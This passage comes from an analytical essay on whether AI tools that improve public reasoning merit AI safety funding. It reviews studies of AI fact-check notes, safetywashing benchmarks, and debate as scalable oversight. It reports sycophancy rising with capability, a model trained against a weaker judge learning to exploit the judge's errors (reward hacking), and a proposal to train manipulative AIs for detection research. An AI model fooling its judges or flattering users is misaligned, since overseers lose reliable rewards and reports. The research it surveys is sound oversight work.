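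Those views show that the notes reached people, but Young did not measure whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. None of the sample notes in the bot's instructions is about AI. They concern a rumour of Donald Trump's death, factories in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, and Rudy Giuliani's car accident. A donor could still hope that more accurate news leads to better politics, but AI policy would be a small part of what benefits.

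The grants probably made AI notes appear sooner, and they may have helped show X that the idea worked. It is less clear whether they changed much in the long run, because X had already opened its system to outside AI writers and its own accounts soon wrote most of the AI notes. But the project took little talent from alignment research, because Young and a lead developer were mostly connecting models that other companies had built.

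### Objections and replies

X's later dominance supports the objection that companies will build these tools anyway because people will pay for accurate answers. Forethought partly agrees. Its 2024 essay advises against building what others will build better, and against clever methods that extra computing power will soon make unnecessary. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that investors probably already want better forecasters.

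The reply is that a company has reasons to talk up its own tool and talk down its rivals'. A mediocre tool that wins people's trust early could then be hard to replace, which Forethought calls "trust lock-in". If AI progress is very fast, a useful tool might also arrive too late unless someone pays to build it early.

This reply justifies some projects much better than others. If the danger is that people will trust the wrong tool, a charity with little money should test the tools that large companies build. Forethought suggests that testing could cost less than competing with those companies. The charity could also build things that companies have less reason to make, such as an LLM trained only on text from before a certain date. Researchers could use that model to test forecasting methods by asking it about later events, which it could not have read about.

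Another objection is that an AI that is good at explaining things can also be good at misleading people. Forethought's answer is to aim for "asymmetric persuasion", which means making an AI much better at convincing people of true claims than of claims in general. Its 2024 essay cited a test in which models seemed more persuasive when arguing for the truth. The later experiments on conspiracy theories found no consistent advantage for the truth, so funders should ask applicants to measure it instead of assuming it. Some of the research is itself risky. For example, Forethought mentions a proposal to train AIs to manipulate people so that researchers can learn to detect the techniques, but the results could also help propagandists.

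The worry that people will rely on AI to judge AI is harder to answer. Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but many questions have no known answer to check against. Forethought gives the example of conceptual research, where an explanation can feel satisfying without clarifying anything, and people are poor at telling the difference. An AI trained on what people found helpful might learn to persuade them instead. An AI trained on another AI's judgements might copy that AI's errors and add more. If each new model kept 95% of the previous model's correct judgements and never corrected a wrong one, only about 60% of the original correct judgements would be left after ten generations.

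Forethought admits it has no clear picture of the solution. For now, the best response is to test methods on questions whose answers the researchers know but hide from the judges.

### A test for safetywashing

If improving public reasoning counts as safety work, then search engines, spreadsheets and every new version of ChatGPT could qualify. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offer a way to narrow the category. The title means presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety.

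Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of test results that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability, counting anything below 40% as low. If the two rankings nearly match, the safety score will probably rise anyway as companies build more capable models.

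| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (used in oversight research) | 78% |
| Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | 89% |
| Brier score on exam questions | 96% (with accuracy) |
| Calibration error on the same questions | 20% (with accuracy) |
| Resisting the urge to agree with the user | −67% |

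The Brier score does badly on this test because it measures accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve its score by being right more often without becoming better calibrated. Sycophancy, by contrast, increased with capability in the models tested. Ordinary progress was making it worse, so work on it was more likely to achieve something that ordinary progress would not. Those models are now old, and the pattern may have changed.

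A quality can still be important when the correlation is high. Accurate chatbots benefit the public whoever pays for them, but AI safety donors may not need to fund them.

The choice of metric can also change the result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined a benchmark that tests whether models can judge if records of AI agents' behaviour are safe. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. The benchmark's official score had a worse flaw, because a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten 5 of the 21 models. Such a program resembles the hypothetical Tool A, which made people doubt true and false claims alike.

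To run a simple version of this test on an epistemic tool, researchers could give some people the tool and others an ordinary chatbot that runs on the same model. If both groups judged claims equally well, the tool would have added nothing to what the model's developer already supplied.

### Scalable oversight and AI debate

The closest technical link between epistemic tools and alignment is scalable oversight, methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided. Developers train AI partly on people's judgements of its answers, so an AI that fools its judges will be rewarded for it. Oversight researchers, like researchers who study AI fact-checks, therefore need to know whether AI help makes human judges more accurate. Forethought says some of the most promising projects are experiments that test which arguments lead people to the truth.

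Much of this research concerns debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. The method's inventors hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which they assign a single AI an answer to argue for, and the answer is wrong about half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate between AIs with advice from a single AI on claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The AIs, all versions of GPT-4o, had relevant scientific sources and answered the judges' questions. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy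 with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

People with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, though the paper's abstract appears to present this as the improvement from debate. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points for both this group and the sceptics. The gap between the two methods was wider for the mainstream group because the single adviser made them less accurate, while the sceptics improved with either method.

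The single-adviser sessions also show how people cope with bad advice. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, about half of them (51%) switched. When they began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% switched. Across all the sessions, people ended up right about 84% of the time with a correct adviser and 37% of the time with an incorrect one. If an adviser is right with probability *a*, its users' accuracy as a percentage should therefore be about

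84 × *a* + 37 × (1 − *a*)

An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match debate's 70.1%, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring people to 79%. Debate therefore beat the single adviser largely because the researchers made the adviser wrong so often. That is a sensible design for studying oversight, where the fear is an AI that deceives its judges. But someone checking a rumour with a reliable chatbot would probably do better with a plain answer than with a debate. (This assumes that people respond to a reliable adviser as they did to an unreliable one. They would probably trust it more.)

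In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants discussed questions with an AI that they knew was usually right. It was right on 75% of these questions. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This gave them no overall advantage, though it did help when the AI was wrong. In a second study, people grew more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

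Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Part of that success seems to have come from people answering the questions they knew the answers to and deferring to the AI on the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as the AI learns what only its users used to know.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with newer debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the debate group started out doing worse than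 guessing and finished less than 8 points above it. The two groups ended 9 points apart, which could easily be chance with only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other.

Pooling several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues combined separate verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy reached 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as people were right 63.0% of the time before talking to each other and 62.2% afterwards. This matters for the design of deliberation tools, because groups may answer factual questions more accurately by voting than by discussing them.

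Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When copies of one model discussed a debate as a panel, judges in the minority switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The opposite was true of panels of different models, but the difference was clear only in panels of seven. Anyone who uses AI to check AI should therefore probably use several different models, which partly answers the worry about copied errors.

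Debate seems to help most when it brings out evidence the judge lacks. According to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat a single adviser when the debaters have read a passage the judge cannot see. The gains were smaller in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. This suggests debate could be useful in public tools. A chatbot promoting a new bridge can leave out the facts against it, but an opponent has a reason to mention them.

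Debate can also change what an AI learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Trained this way, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained it to criticise solutions and showed the judge each criticism, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the criticisms, 72.6% without them, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

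Without a word limit, though, the critic won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long arguments. No people judged these debates, and mathematics has clear answers, unlike most policy questions. Even so, this work is alignment research in the narrow sense, because it affects what the AI learns to aim for.

The results may not fully apply to public tools. Rahman and colleagues paid people to spend about 11 minutes on each claim, far longer than most people spend on a post in their feed. Forethought also suspects that the arguments that help people find a hidden flaw in code may differ from those that help them judge a deal with China over AI.

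### Which tools deserve safety money?

The objections and experiments suggest four conditions for a project that wants safety funding, whatever its supporters call it:

1. **Accuracy:** People judge true and false claims better with the tool than with whatever they would otherwise have used.
2. **Robustness:** They do not do much worse than they would alone when the AI is wrong.
3. **Relevance:** The tool improves decisions about AI, either directly or through people who influence them.
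4. **Added value:** Without the money, nobody would build the tool in time or in a form that people could trust.

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Relevance | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written crowd notes | Plausible, but studies have measured ratings instead of beliefs | Unknown: raters block some wrong notes, but nobody has checked a sample of those on display | Weak | Low for note writers, higher for independent checks |
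| Chatbots | Good when the answers are right, but no detectable advantage over web search | Poor, because people accept many wrong answers | Weak for the public, stronger for officials who seek advice | Low for chatbots, higher for tests of flattery and one-sidedness |
| AI forecasting | Good in the largest experiment, which used an old model | Mixed: bad advice may push a whole group the same way | Potentially strong if it covers the effects of AI policies | Low for short-term questions, higher for cause and effect |
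| AI-mediated deliberation | Unknown, because studies have measured agreement | Unknown, and the best-known mediator cannot check facts | Possible, for example in a citizens' assembly on AI | Moderate, because few customers would pay for it |
| AI debate before human judges | Gains of 7 and 16 points in two experiments | Fairly good, because an opponent can expose errors | Strong, because it could help people oversee AI | Moderate, because AI companies do some of this research |

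None of the four kinds of public tool clearly meets every condition. Forecasting has the best claim to count as alignment work, because it could help a government decide whether to restrict a powerful model. But companies already compete to predict short-term events, so safety donors could fund work on questions of cause and effect instead.

For notes and chatbots, money would do more good if spent on testing than on building. Experts could check a random sample of the AI notes that X displays. At little extra cost, researchers who study chatbots could include some wrong answers in experiments they already plan to run, and then tell participants the truth.

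Donors who expect advanced AI to take decades could reasonably put less weight on direct relevance, because a gradual improvement in public debate would have time to affect AI policy. Those who expect it within a few years have more reason to fund tools for the people who will make the decisions.
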